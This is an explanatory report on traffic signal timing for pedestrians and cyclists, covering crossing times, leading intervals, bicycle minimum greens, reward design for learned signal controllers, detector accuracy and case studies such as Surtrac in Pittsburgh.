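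Crossing on red is not always dangerous. In the Canadian study, people who looked at the traffic before crossing had nearly six times the odds of starting on red, probably because they were looking for a gap. Fewer people crossed on red where the road had more lanes. In Utah, only 5% to 6% of crossings put someone in the path of traffic with a conflicting green light for 5 seconds or more. Many of the others who started on the steady hand signal crossed alongside parallel traffic, probably because nobody had pressed the button for a walk signal.

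Singleton and colleagues also compared these violations with ten years of crash records. Junctions where more pedestrians started crossing on the steady hand tended to have more pedestrian crashes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.19. This may overstate the link, because the researchers counted violations per hour and crashes per year, and both rise with the number of people who walk at a junction.

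### When the crossing time runs out

The clearance time depends on an assumed walking speed, usually 3.5 feet per second. NCHRP Research Report 969 proposes measuring the lowest pedestrian speed accommodated, which shows the effect of this assumption. In its simplest form, this speed is the crossing length divided by the time between a person's first step and the release of conflicting traffic.

A pedestrian who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 16.8 seconds to use the 42-foot crossing from the earlier example. The exclusive pedestrian phase lasts 19 seconds, so this person must step off within 2.2 seconds of the walking figure appearing to finish in time. Pedestrians may lawfully step off at any point in the 7-second walk interval, but someone at this speed who does so at the end of it will have covered only 30 feet when the phase ends 12 seconds later. The remaining 12 feet, about the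 width of a traffic lane, take another 4.8 seconds.

The table shows how the measure changes with the two timings, in feet per second.

| Walk interval + clearance time | Lowest speed, starting at once | Lowest speed, starting at the end of the walk interval | Latest safe start at 2.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 12 = 16 s | 2.6 | 3.5 | none |
| 7 + 12 = 19 s | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 s |
| 7 + 15 = 22 s | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 s |

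With the 4-second walk interval, a walker who starts from a push button 6 feet behind the kerb cannot finish in time even by leaving at once, because the walker needs 19.2 seconds and the whole phase lasts 19 seconds.

NACTO's *Short Signal Cycles* advises that people who walk at 2.5 to 3 feet per second should be able to finish crossing if they start when the walk interval begins, even where the clearance time assumes a speed of 3.5 feet per second. It adds that some people with impaired mobility walk at only 2 feet per second. They would need 21 seconds for the 42-foot crossing.

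How many people this affects depends on who is crossing. According to Kittelson, about 8% of adults aged 60 or under and 26% of older adults walk slower than 3.5 feet per second. In Utah, only 3% of crossings were that slow, but Singleton and colleagues caution that people may hurry when the time is short, so the recorded speeds may be faster than people would choose.

The Canadian observers found that, among pedestrians who started crossing on green, those aged about 65 and over had 3.7 times the odds of finishing on red compared with other adults, and 4.8 times the odds compared with teenagers and young adults. The observers judged ages by eye, but differences in walking speed would produce this pattern.

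Giving pedestrians more time to cross seems to prevent crashes. *Interventions to reduce pedestrian road traffic injuries*, a systematic review, includes a New York study in which pedestrian crashes fell by 51% at junctions where the city had lengthened the crossing time, relative to similar untreated junctions.

### Turning vehicles

At most junctions, pedestrians crossing on green still face turning vehicles, whose drivers may fail to see them or give way. A leading pedestrian interval reduces this risk by starting the walk signal a few seconds before parallel traffic gets a green light, so people are already in the crossing, where drivers can see them. In 7 seconds, someone walking at 3.5 feet per second covers 24.5 feet, more than half of the example crossing.

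The largest body of evidence on giving pedestrians a head start comes from New York. Healthbeat's *Giving pedestrians a head start at intersections reduces injuries, Columbia researchers find* (2025) describes a study of 6,003 junctions by Siddhesh Zadey, Christopher Morrison and other researchers at Columbia University. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *New York City intersections see one third fewer pedestrian injuries*, the head start was associated with 33% fewer pedestrian injuries and 65% fewer fatal pedestrian crashes in daylight.

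The New York City Council reported a much smaller figure for the same city, linking leading intervals to a 13% fall in casualties. It looked at junctions treated between 2015 and 2021, with at least two years of data before and after each change. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third estimate in its literature review, a 42% lower risk of pedestrian crashes. All three estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Cities tend to treat junctions after unusually bad years, when crashes would probably have fallen anyway, so a study that does not correct for this will overstate the benefit.

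An exclusive pedestrian phase removes all turning conflicts if drivers may not turn on red. *Pedestrian Interactions at Signalized Intersections* (Brodeur-Ouimet, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) compared Quebec City, which mostly uses exclusive phases, with Montreal, which mostly uses leading intervals. Observers recorded an interaction whenever a moving vehicle crossed a pedestrian's path within about 2 metres, which happened in 17% of 1,998 crossings. With other factors held constant, the odds of an interaction were 66% lower in Quebec City. The type of phase differed only between the cities, so any difference in how people drive in them could explain part of the gap.

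Far more people also crossed on red in Quebec City, where those who obeyed the signals waited 45 seconds on average, compared with 33 in Montreal. Exclusive pedestrian phases protect people who wait for them, but a long wait leads others to cross without that protection.

The studies that Chan and colleagues review differ on how often this happens. Comparisons in the United States and Israel found fewer pedestrian collisions with exclusive phases, particularly where pedestrian numbers were moderate. In California and Alberta, conflicts fell but violations rose after cities introduced exclusive phases. In Connecticut, pedestrians were no more likely to cross on red at signals with exclusive phases than elsewhere.

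Kothuri, Kading and their co-authors simulated a junction in Portland, Oregon, and found that a leading pedestrian interval increased vehicle delay without changing pedestrian delay. An exclusive pedestrian phase with diagonal crossing, often called a Barnes dance, increased delay for everyone, including pedestrians.

### Who bears the cost

Pedestrians who cross on red shorten their wait, so the full delay falls on people who can't or won't take that risk. In Quebec City, the average wait was 30 seconds for all observed pedestrians and 45 seconds for those who obeyed the signal.

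Children are one such group. Their odds of starting to cross on red were 0.07 times those of older people, although the Canadian observers saw only 67 children. In Utah, groups that included a child were also less likely to cross against the signal.

Blind people can't look for a gap in the traffic, so they depend on the signal more than sighted pedestrians do. Miladi and colleagues note that people with visual impairments prefer exclusive phases, which have the longer waits in Quebec City. Many blind pedestrians judge when to cross by the sound of parallel traffic moving off, but with a leading interval that sound comes several seconds after the walk signal begins. Without an audible signal, they lose the head start and part of their crossing time.

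Short crossing times mainly affect slow walkers. In Utah, roughly 15% or more of older adults, children and wheelchair users crossed at less than 4 feet per second, the walking speed the state then assumed. The same was true of people pushing strollers or carrying loads. Quebec City assumes a similarly fast 1.2 metres (3.9 feet) per second and generally gives pedestrians only the minimum time needed to cross at that speed. Montreal assumes 1.1 metres per second, and 1.0 or 0.9 near some schools, clinics and retirement homes.

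In a study by Brodeur-Ouimet and colleagues, people with canes, crutches, walkers or similar aids had 2.2 times the odds of a close interaction with a vehicle. They made up only 2% of the sample, about 40 people, so the true ratio could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to 4.6. Age alone made no clear difference.

### What short cycles cost

The usual advice is to keep cycles short. PEDSAFE's *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System* recommends cycles under 90 seconds where possible and longer walk intervals. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Options for reducing pedestrian delays at traffic signals* (2021) suggests setting a maximum cycle length based on how well it serves pedestrians.

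The main objection to shorter cycles is that more frequent phase changes reduce capacity. If each cycle loses 10 seconds, as in the earlier example, the two streets share 50 minutes of green per hour under a 60-second cycle and 55 minutes under a 120-second one. On a crowded road, that difference can determine whether the queues clear, and buses wait in those queues too. Coordinating neighbouring signals can also pit pedestrian delay against total delay. Kothuri, Koonce and colleagues (2015) found in simulation that pedestrians waited less when each signal ran independently, but that coordination gave the lowest total delay in heavy traffic.

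Leading intervals worsen this conflict. A 7-second head start on both streets takes 14 seconds of vehicle green from every cycle. This cuts vehicle green per hour from 50 minutes to 36 with a 60-second cycle, and from 55 to 48 with a 120-second cycle. Combining short waits with a head start therefore reduces road capacity much more than either does alone.

A short cycle may leave pedestrians too little time to cross, mainly on wide streets. NACTO calculates that someone walking at 3 feet per second crosses a 75-foot street in 25 seconds, which fits into half of an evenly divided 60-second cycle. Wider streets, or a third phase to separate turning vehicles from pedestrians, may need a longer cycle. The systematic review lists longer cycles among the changes that benefited pedestrians in one study. They probably helped because the extra crossing time outweighed the longer wait.

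Skipping pedestrian phases that nobody needs is another way to save time. *Intelligent traffic detection for pedestrian-sensitive traffic light control and other safety applications*, by Eggers, Markowski and Hesse, describes a German system that counts waiting pedestrians, measures how long they have waited and requests the pedestrian phase without a button press. The researchers expect that skipping unrequested phases will help pedestrians as well as drivers, because the time saved brings the next requested green sooner. They were still testing this in simulation, ahead of a trial at a junction in Potsdam.

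Skipping the pedestrian phase when nobody is waiting can save more time where fewer people walk. If pedestrians arrive independently at an average of one a minute, nobody arrives in 37% of 60-second cycles, so the controller can often skip the phase. At ten a minute, it almost never can. For busy crossings, Singleton and colleagues suggest a walk interval in every cycle, whether or not anyone has pressed the button. They acknowledge that this may lengthen the cycle and make everyone wait longer, including pedestrians.

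A controller can make this trade-off without learning. Kothuri, Kading and their co-authors wrote a set of rules that switches a signal to a mode more favourable to pedestrians when traffic conditions allow. They installed it at sites in Portland, Mesa and Flagstaff, where it reduced pedestrian delay outside peak hours.

### What learned controllers change

The crash studies of leading intervals and exclusive phases and the observations of people crossing on red all concern conventional signals. Researchers studying learned controllers have mainly measured waiting time in simulation, so any link between those waits and injuries is an inference.

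The inference is reasonable for moderate waits, since a pedestrian at the kerb can't tell what kind of controller is causing the delay. There is little field evidence for the longest waits. The learned controllers in the Manchester simulation produced average waits of up to 850 seconds, while the longest average at the Canadian junctions was 99 seconds. Most people who are able to cross on red would probably do so long before 850 seconds had passed, but nobody has measured how many would, or how carefully they would choose when to cross.

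MOMSATC, a system designed by Chan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring safety. A trained model predicts the risk and delay that different signal timings would cause, and an optimisation procedure chooses among the timings. The risk estimate accounts for the likelihood of a conflict and the severity of the injury, and the researchers convert it into money based on what people would pay to avoid such harm. In a case study, the system reduced the estimated risk to pedestrians and vehicles but moderately increased delay. The study did not count actual injuries. MOMSATC is also not strictly a learned controller, because only its predictions come from training.

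Short crossing times carry over from conventional signals more directly. If the signal equipment enforces the usual walk and clearance times, a learned controller can't shorten them, and the person walking at 2.5 feet per second has the same 2.2 seconds to set off. A reward based on pedestrian delay doesn't encourage longer crossing times, because it counts only the wait at the kerb.

Crossing on red can also distort what a controller learns when its reward does include pedestrians. If the reward penalises the number of people waiting at the kerb, the penalty falls when someone crosses on red, just as it does when they cross on green. A controller that keeps learning on the street could therefore learn to allow long waits at crossings where impatient people leave early. Engineers can detect the problem by counting people who cross on green separately from those who cross on red.

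## What cyclists need from a signal

Engineers calculate a walk interval and a clearance time for pedestrians, but cyclists usually ride on the green timed for cars. That green can be long enough for cars to clear the junction and still end while a cyclist is in the middle of it.

### Neither a slow car nor a fast pedestrian

Traffic engineers sometimes treat cyclists as vehicles and sometimes as pedestrians, according to Mead & Hunt, a US engineering consultancy. Cyclists differ from both. They stop more quickly than cars but take longer to cross, hills and weather affect them more, and starting again after a stop takes effort.

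Cyclists also gain speed slowly. By the cautious figures that US engineers use, a cyclist starting from rest takes 6.5 seconds to catch up with a pedestrian who steps off at once. After 10 seconds, the cyclist has covered 61 feet and the pedestrian 35.

### The time a cyclist needs to cross

The standard US formula comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). For a cyclist who starts from rest, the crossing time is

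T = t + V / 2a + (W + L) / V

Here t is the reaction time, V the speed the cyclist reaches, a the acceleration, W the width of the crossing and L the length of the bicycle. The last term is the time the crossing would take at full speed. The middle term adds the time lost getting up to that speed.

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems 2021 Update, Volume 1* (2022) gives typical values of 1 second, 14.7 feet per second (10 mph), 1.5 feet per second squared and 6 feet. For an 80-foot crossing:

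- reaction: 1 second
- getting up to speed: 14.7 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 4.9 seconds
- crossing: (80 + 6) ÷ 14.7 = 5.85 seconds

The cyclist needs about 11.8 seconds in total to cross. A signal with 5 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 1 of all-red provides 9, nearly 3 seconds too few. When the cross traffic gets its green, the cyclist's front wheel is 48 feet past the stop line and has 32 feet to go, more than the width of two traffic lanes.

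The bicycle minimum green is the crossing time minus the yellow and the all-red, or 7.8 seconds in this example. California's rule gives nearly the same answer. According to *Signal Timing and Phasing for Bicycles*, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), the minimum green, yellow and all-red should total at least 6 seconds plus (W + 6) ÷ 14.7, which is 11.9 seconds here.

Assuming a lower speed lengthens the crossing only slightly, while assuming slower acceleration lengthens it more. The 2022 guidelines expected AASHTO to lower the assumed speed to 13 feet per second to cover more kinds of rider, and Iowa DOT suggests 8 mph (11.7 feet per second) to allow for children and older people. These speeds lengthen the crossing to only 11.9 and 12.2 seconds, because a rider with a lower top speed reaches it sooner. A rider who accelerates at 1 foot per second squared needs about 14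 seconds.

A rider who accelerates at 3 feet per second squared, twice the typical value, needs only 9.3 seconds. The shortfall therefore mainly affects people who start slowly. The formula also assumes constant acceleration, whereas *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* shows that acceleration rises at first and then falls as the cyclist gains speed.

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) still uses the formula from AASHTO's 2012 guide, although AASHTO published a new edition in 2024 with a new chapter on traffic signals for cyclists.

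A longer minimum green doesn't help a cyclist who is already moving and enters just as the green ends. At 14.7 feet per second, this rider needs 5.9 seconds to clear the 80-foot crossing but has only the 4 seconds of yellow and all-red. The shortfall grows with the width of the street. Mead & Hunt calculate that a 100-foot crossing needs about 3 seconds of all-red for cars at 25 mph and nearly 7 for a cyclist at 10 mph. Giving everyone 7 seconds of all-red would cut capacity and could tempt more drivers to run the red. NACTO's *Signal Operations* suggests extending the all-red at very large junctions only when detectors pick up a cyclist during the yellow.

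### How a controller cuts the green short

Suppose a car and a cyclist are waiting side by side on a side street to cross an 80-foot main road, at a signal with actuated control and a 5-second minimum green. The car clears within a few seconds and no other vehicle arrives, so the controller ends the green at 5 seconds. By then the cyclist has been moving for 4 seconds and has covered 12 feet. After the yellow and all-red, the main road gets its green while the cyclist is still crossing. Drivers who have been waiting there can see the cyclist and hold back, but those who reach the junction at speed just as the light changes have less time to react.

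A learned controller with a queue-based reward has an incentive to switch before a cyclist has finished crossing. Researchers usually count a vehicle as queuing only when it has almost stopped. *A deep reinforcement learning solution to help reduce the cost* (Magnana, Rivano and Chiabaut, 2023), for example, sets the threshold at 0.5 km/h. A cyclist who has started to cross drops out of the count, so holding the green for them doesn't improve the reward, while every car queuing on the main road adds to the penalty. A larger mode weight for cyclists doesn't help, because it multiplies a count that has already fallen to zero. The signal therefore needs a minimum green that is long enough for a cyclist to cross and that the controller cannot shorten.

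Cyclists can benefit from green time given to pedestrians. The walk interval and clearance time for an 80-foot crossing take about 30 seconds, far more than a cyclist needs. At a signal with push buttons, the green is therefore too short for cyclists mostly when nobody has pressed the button. The National Academies' guidelines note that young cyclists often use the crosswalk and its button.

The table applies the crossing-time values above to some minimum greens that cities use or NACTO recommends. It assumes 3 seconds of yellow and 1 of all-red, except in Davis, California, where the all-red for bicycles is 2 seconds.

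| Setting | Minimum green | Widest street a cyclist can clear |
|---|---|---|
| NACTO, shortest | 4 s | 31 ft |
| Portland, Oregon, where cyclists may be present | 5 s | 42 ft |
| Portland, major city bikeways | 8 s | 84 ft |
| NACTO, preferred on bikeways | 8 s | 84 ft |
| Davis, approaches with many cyclists | 12 s | 157 ft |

Raising the minimum green from 5 to 8 seconds takes at most 3 seconds per cycle from other traffic, and no time if a queue would have kept the signal green that long anyway. A controller with bicycle detection can apply the longer minimum only when a cyclist is there.

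### Bicycle signals and turning vehicles

Six of the 28 treatments in the National Academies' NCHRP Research Report 969 address cyclists' special needs, including minimum green. Kittelson's summary of the report also lists yellow and all-red times suited to bicycles, detection, and coordination of signals for cyclists. One form of coordination helps with two-stage left turns, in which a cyclist rides straight across, waits at the far corner and then crosses the other street. This turn avoids merging across traffic but takes two greens, so the wait depends on how soon the second green follows the first.

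A separate bicycle signal can give cyclists their own green and clearance time, and can keep cyclists apart from turning vehicles. Research in Montreal cited by Magnana and colleagues suggests that conflicts with motor vehicles, especially those turning right, significantly raise cyclists' risk of a collision.

ITE describes a US federal interim approval for bicycle signals that bans conflicting vehicle turns while the bicycle signal is green or yellow. *Part 4H Bicycle Signals*, a copy of the current California rules, keeps that restriction. Caltrans (2026) also forbids a phase in which cyclists from all directions go at once, as pedestrians may, because cyclists can travel much faster than pedestrians.

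Turning vehicles therefore need a phase of their own, or engineers must ban the turn. NACTO's *Urban Bikeway Design Guide* warns that at many urban junctions, fully separate phases lengthen the wait for everyone, including cyclists, and that people may then ignore the signal. It recommends short cycles, a turning phase that runs only when a vehicle triggers it, and detectors ahead of the junction to request or extend the bicycle green. Where delays would be excessive, it recommends instead letting drivers turn across the bikeway after giving way, with corner islands to slow them down.

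A leading bicycle interval, the cycling version of the leading pedestrian interval, is a compromise. The head start is typically 3 seconds, so it helps a slow starter little. A stopped cyclist who takes 1 second to react and then accelerates at 1.5 feet per second squared is only 3 feet past the line after those 3 seconds, and 27 feet past it after 7.

### Green waves at cycling speed

On a coordinated road, engineers stagger the start of green from one signal to the next, creating a green wave for vehicles travelling at a chosen speed. For example, signals might be 600 feet apart, each with a 60-second cycle and 36 seconds of green for the main road. If engineers time the wave for 30 mph, each signal turns green 14 seconds after the one before. A cyclist at 12 mph takes 34 seconds to cover the distance and falls 20 seconds further behind the wave at every signal.

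A cyclist who sets off at the start of a green reaches the next signal 20 seconds into its green and rides through. The cyclist reaches the following signal 41 seconds after its green began, when it has already ended, and waits about 19 seconds. This pattern repeats, so cyclists stop at every second signal on a road where drivers meet no red lights.

An offset of 34 seconds would give the cyclist an unbroken run. Drivers going 30 mph would then often arrive before the green and gain nothing by hurrying, which NACTO counts as an advantage. NACTO considers green waves of 10 to 18 mph often compatible with both cycling and buses on urban streets. They are easiest to arrange on one-way streets, because an offset that suits one direction of a two-way street may not suit the other.

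In Washington, DC, Mead & Hunt's engineers coordinated the signals along the 15th Street cycle track for cyclists at 12 to 13 mph and drivers at the speed limit. They adjusted the timings repeatedly to balance delays and stops for the two groups. They could not remove every stop, so they aimed to widen the cyclists' window of green and avoid consecutive stops. Timing signals for cyclists alone suits streets with very little motor traffic, and the consultancy described a planned pilot of this kind on I Street SW.

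There is much more advice on such timing than evidence of what it achieves. ITE and Mead & Hunt describe the settings that Davis, Portland and Washington use, but neither gives before-and-after figures for cyclists' waits, stops or crashes. Measuring the benefit takes extra work because the usual timing software doesn't calculate delay for cyclists or pedestrians. According to NCHRP Research Report 969, engineers can use the average pedestrian delay as an estimate where cyclists follow the pedestrian signal.

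### Learned controllers that include cyclists

Few researchers have trained a controller with cyclists in mind. Magnana and colleagues include them in the simulated traffic, the controller's observations and the reward. LemgoRL, a simulation of a real German road network, includes them in its traffic. There may be other examples, because the review figures that Chen and colleagues quote cover pedestrians and non-private vehicles but not cyclists. *Back to Basics* (2021) is more typical and only suggests, in its discussion, that later work could add bicycle lanes to the observations and a separate bicycle weight to the reward.

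Magnana and colleagues asked how much waiting it costs to give cyclists their own green phases. They simulated a junction of two streets in SUMO, with one car lane and one bicycle lane on each approach, and took the traffic from hourly counts on the Boulevard du Montparnasse in Paris on a sunny Tuesday in June 2023. The controller saw how many vehicles were in each 5-metre stretch of lane and how fast they were moving. Every 10 seconds it chose among four phases, one for cars and one for bicycles on each street. Its reward was

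R = −(waiting bicycles + waiting cars)²

For comparison, the researchers simulated a fixed-time signal that let cars and bicycles cross together. Adding bicycle phases to this signal made the average wait 4.24 times as long, because traffic in each lane had to wait through three other greens. With bicycle phases, the average wait was 1.71 times the original under actuated control and 1.25 times under the learned controller. The learned controller produced shorter waits than actuated control in every hour of the day. At night, its waits were also shorter than those at the signal without bicycle phases, because it could skip empty lanes instead of following a fixed order.

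The learned controller's advantage over actuated control shrank as traffic grew. Magnana and colleagues varied the number of cyclists from half to 1.5 times the original count. The learned controller kept total waiting below that of actuated control up to 1.4 times the count, but did worse at 1.5. As the number of cyclists rose to 1.2 times the original, their average wait stayed flat or fell, while drivers waited longer. The researchers suggest that the controller waits for a lane to fill to a certain level before serving it, and more cyclists fill their lane sooner.

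The reward formula favours clearing the larger queue first. If ten cars and one cyclist are waiting on different streets, the penalty is 11² = 121. Clearing the cars reduces it to 1, but clearing the cyclist reduces it only to 100. A cyclist alone on a quiet street could therefore wait a long time, and the published averages would not show it.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes cyclists hard to serve. Every simulated rider obeys the signal, although studies the researchers cite found that 40% to 60% of observed cyclists ran a red light. No simulated vehicle turns left. The researchers measured waiting but not collisions, so the safety benefit of the separate phases is an assumption.

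### How much a cyclist should count

A person-weighted reward would count a cyclist as one person, the same as a driver alone in a car. This treats their lost time equally but leaves out the physical effort a cyclist needs to restart after a stop. A rider and bicycle weighing 90 kg need about 1,300 joules to return to 12 mph. If steady riding at that speed takes 80 watts, each restart takes about as much energy as 16 seconds of riding.

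A larger mode weight accounts poorly for this effort, because the effort depends on the number of stops, not their length. Suppose one timing plan stops a cyclist twice for 5 seconds each, and another stops the cyclist once for 12 seconds. Under a reward based on waiting time, the first plan scores better, with 10 seconds against 12, whatever weight cyclists have. Adding a penalty of 16 seconds per stop changes the totals to 42 and 28 seconds, so the second plan scores better.

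The size of the penalty is a value judgement. Equating effort with time assumes that riders dislike the two equally, but some may not mind the exercise. The effort also varies, since restarting uphill is harder and an electric bicycle's motor does part of the work. A city that wants more people to cycle might set the penalty higher than the effort alone justifies, but buses and cars would then stop more often to keep cyclists moving.

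## What detectors see and whom they miss

A mode weight helps only the road users that the detectors register. A cyclist they miss at the stop line may have to wait until a car pulls up behind. Detectors also differ in what they report, and most were designed for cars.

### How a detector turns a road user into a number

An induction loop is a coil of wire buried in the road, with an alternating current running through it. Metal above the coil changes its inductance, which makes the electronics switch the output on. The number of times the output switches on gives a vehicle count, and the time it stays on shows how much of the time something is over the loop. The loop doesn't detect pedestrians, and it detects a bicycle only if it is sensitive enough and the wheels are close to the wire, so some cities paint a mark where cyclists should stop.

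Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance and speed from the echo. People return a weaker echo than cars. Some units also register only moving objects, so they miss anyone standing still at the kerb.

An engineer draws zones on a camera's picture, and software reports what enters them. The camera can count pedestrians too, but only if it points at the kerb and the engineer has drawn a zone there. Thermal cameras work the same way but detect body heat, so they need no light.

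LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled about 30 metres, to an object 15 metres away and back. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points, which software searches for the shapes of people.

The first press of a push button places a call, which the controller stores until the walk signal comes on, and further presses have no effect.

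A vehicle can report its own position, speed and type by radio, as buses and emergency vehicles often do when they request a green light. Phones can do the same for pedestrians, but only those who carry one with the right app.

### One call for thirty people

*3D-LiDAR-based Pedestrian Detection for Demand-Oriented Traffic Light Control* (Sprute, Hufen and colleagues, 2023) lists three drawbacks of push buttons: people have to press them, and they don't show how many people are waiting or whether any need extra time. If ten drivers and 30 pedestrians are waiting, a camera counts ten cars and the button registers one call. A reward that weights everyone equally but relies on these counts gives the 30 pedestrians together a tenth of the drivers' weight.

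A larger mode weight can't correct this, because multiplying each call by 30 would give the right weight to this crowd but 30 times too much to someone crossing alone.

An estimate based on time does better. Suppose the first person to arrive presses the button and others follow at an average rate of r per second. After t seconds, the expected number of people waiting and their total waiting time are

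n = 1 + rt

total wait = t + ½rt²

If ten pedestrians arrive per minute, then 60 seconds after the first one presses the button, on average 11 people are waiting and their waits total 360 seconds. A reward that treats the button call as one person counts only 60 of those seconds. The estimate assumes a steady arrival rate, so it fails when people arrive in bursts, for example when a train has just unloaded.

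Pedestrian detection also fails when nobody presses the button. MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians* describes complaints in Seattle after a change to the signals on Mercer Street. A television station found that most crossings there gave people 15 to 25 seconds, down from nearly a minute. The city's transport department replied that the system has no input about pedestrians unless they press the button.

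Vehicle detectors don't count the people inside each vehicle. A designer who wants a person-weighted reward can assume an average number for each type of vehicle. This works fairly well for cars, since most carry one or two people and the errors even out over a queue, but it works poorly for buses. With an assumed load of 20, a bus with 40 passengers counts for half its true weight and a bus with two counts for ten times its true weight. Sensors at the doors can count passengers getting on and off, and the bus can send the total to the signal by radio. Small errors add up along the route, so the operator has to reset the count, usually at the terminus.

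### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control) at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in June 2012. It plans schedules and does not use reinforcement learning, though news reports often call it artificial intelligence.

*Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes how the software at each junction groups approaching vehicles into "jobs", each with a vehicle count, an arrival time and a departure time. The software then searches for the order of jobs that gives the least total delay to vehicles, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic. It can repeat this planning every second, according to *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013).

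The developers evaluated the pilot by driving through the area before and after installation. Travel times fell by 25% and waiting times by 40%. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) repeats the 40% figure and also reports a 20% cut in emissions. Both sets of results cover only vehicles.

Surtrac's cameras counted vehicles as they approached, reached the stop line and left, but the system registered pedestrians only as a pending call from the button. At a junction on Penn Avenue, Xie and colleagues recorded about 1,800 vehicles and ten pedestrian calls an hour for much of the day. They wrote that vehicles have high priority there if the aim is to reduce delay per person. They also noted that many pedestrians cross at this junction, and that many arrive after someone else has pressed the button. Ten calls could therefore represent far more than ten pedestrians,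 but the system could not count them.

Complaints followed as the network grew. Pedestrians near Bakery Square found the timing of the walk signals confusing, and the city adjusted it, a city traffic engineer told Daniels (2015) in *CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion*. In The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart*, Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling group BikePGH, said that pressing the button did not seem to bring the walk signal any sooner and that this encouraged jaywalking. By 2022, Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reported that people walking and cycling had noticed longer waits while cars idled less. These are observations by people who used the crossings, and nobody can say how much longer they waited without measured waits from before and after.

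Popular Science attributes the problem to cameras trained on vehicles. That is probably only part of the explanation. The scheduler minimised vehicle delay, so even a perfect count of the people at the kerb would not have changed its schedules unless the developers had also changed that objective. Derr similarly doubted that sensors alone would fix the problem.

The developers had begun making changes by 2013. They added a rule that lets a pedestrian call, or more than one car waiting on a side street, trigger a phase change just after the main stream of traffic has passed. Later, at the city's request, they upgraded all 50 junctions then in the network. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* says that the developers projected, from selected junctions, that the share of walk time would rise by 20% to 70%.

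Two other additions collect data from road users' own devices. PedPal, a phone app for people with disabilities, sends the signal the time its user needs to cross. It also follows the user's progress and extends the green if necessary (Smith, 2019, *Smart Infrastructure for Urban Mobility*). Routecast collects data from buses, connected cars, e-bikes and phones. In early tests, traffic moved through the network up to 35% faster when vehicles shared their routes.

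Pittsburgh has also taken steps that depend less on detection. *SPC Traffic Ops and Safety Meeting* (City of Pittsburgh, 2022) reports that most of the city's signals ran in pedestrian recall, in which the controller acts as if someone had pressed the button in every cycle. The city was also testing cameras that detect pedestrians and preparing to buy an adaptive system for all modes. The city's Department of Mobility and Infrastructure (DOMI, 2025) describes a pilot in which an exclusive pedestrian phase runs in every cycle, whether or not anyone presses the button. Miovision, which now sells Surtrac, says the system can include pedestrians and cyclists according to each agency's priorities.

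### How often sensors miss people

Newer sensors can count pedestrians, but how well they work depends on who is crossing. FHWA tested two kinds at its research centre in Virginia, where staff crossed the road at a junction and at a mid-block crossing, by day and by night, at two speeds. The table shows the share of people each sensor detected, as reported in FHWA's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data Quality With Lidar Sensors* and *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volume Data*.

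| Who crossed | LiDAR | Thermal |
|---|---|---|
| One adult | 100% | 87% |
| One adult in heavy clothing | not tested | 99% |
| Child-size dummy | 0% | 99% |
| Wheelchair user | 66% | 97% |
| Cyclist | 58% | 99% |
| Scooter user | 42% | 99% |
| Three adults together | 33% | 47% |

The LiDAR results come from a single unit with its maker's software, so they don't show what LiDAR can do in general. The unit's position seems to have mattered a great deal. It detected slow wheelchair users in all 16 trials at the mid-block crossing but in none of the 16 at the junction, where people started almost directly beneath it. Speed also mattered at the junction, where the unit detected cyclists in 12 of 16 trials at 5 mph but in one of 16 at 10 mph. FHWA suspects that the child-size dummy's path did not suit the sensor and calls for another test. In the thermal test, heating pads simulated the dummy's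 body heat.

Both sensors counted groups poorly. Two people side by side merge into one shape, and if the shape is too large, the thermal software no longer classes it as a pedestrian. When three staff members walked shoulder to shoulder in a pilot test, the thermal sensors counted nobody. These sensors count crowds worst, even though a person-weighted reward should respond most strongly to them.

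Darkness made little difference to detection. Excluding the groups, the LiDAR unit detected 53% of people both by day and by night, while the thermal sensors detected 94% by day and over 99% at night. FHWA did not test either sensor in bad weather, although the manufacturers say both work in fog, rain and snow. The National Academies also describe thermal sensors as insensitive to rain, snow and wind. The LiDAR test included staff of various ages and races, but FHWA does not break down the results by race or skin tone, so it is unclear whether detection varies with either. This question matters most for ordinary cameras, which rely on contrast in visible light.

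Neither sensor could tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. A controller that gives the longer bicycle minimum green only when it detects a cyclist therefore could not rely on these sensors, and a missed cyclist would get the shorter green meant for cars. FHWA also counted people as they crossed, so detection rates could be higher or lower for people waiting at the kerb, whom most pedestrian rewards depend on detecting.

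### KI4PED

The German project KI4PED set out to detect pedestrians without requiring them to press a button. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA in Lemgo and the signal company Stührenberg started it in October 2021 with federal funding, according to the institute's *Sicherer. Schneller. Komfortabler* (2021).

LiDAR sensors scan the area around the crossing, and software trained on such scans detects and tracks people. It also sorts them by vulnerability, for example by identifying people with strollers, as IRCAI's *KI4PED* (2025) describes. A second model predicts from people's movements whether they intend to cross. If it predicts that they do, the system requests a green for them, possibly before they reach the kerb. Someone detected 10 metres away who walks at 1.1 metres per second gains about 9 seconds over pressing the button on arrival. The system can also lengthen the green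 for slower people and larger groups, and serve larger groups sooner.

A system that predicts whether people intend to cross can stop traffic when nobody wants to cross. It can also miss someone who does and leave them waiting, and that person may believe the signal has already registered them.

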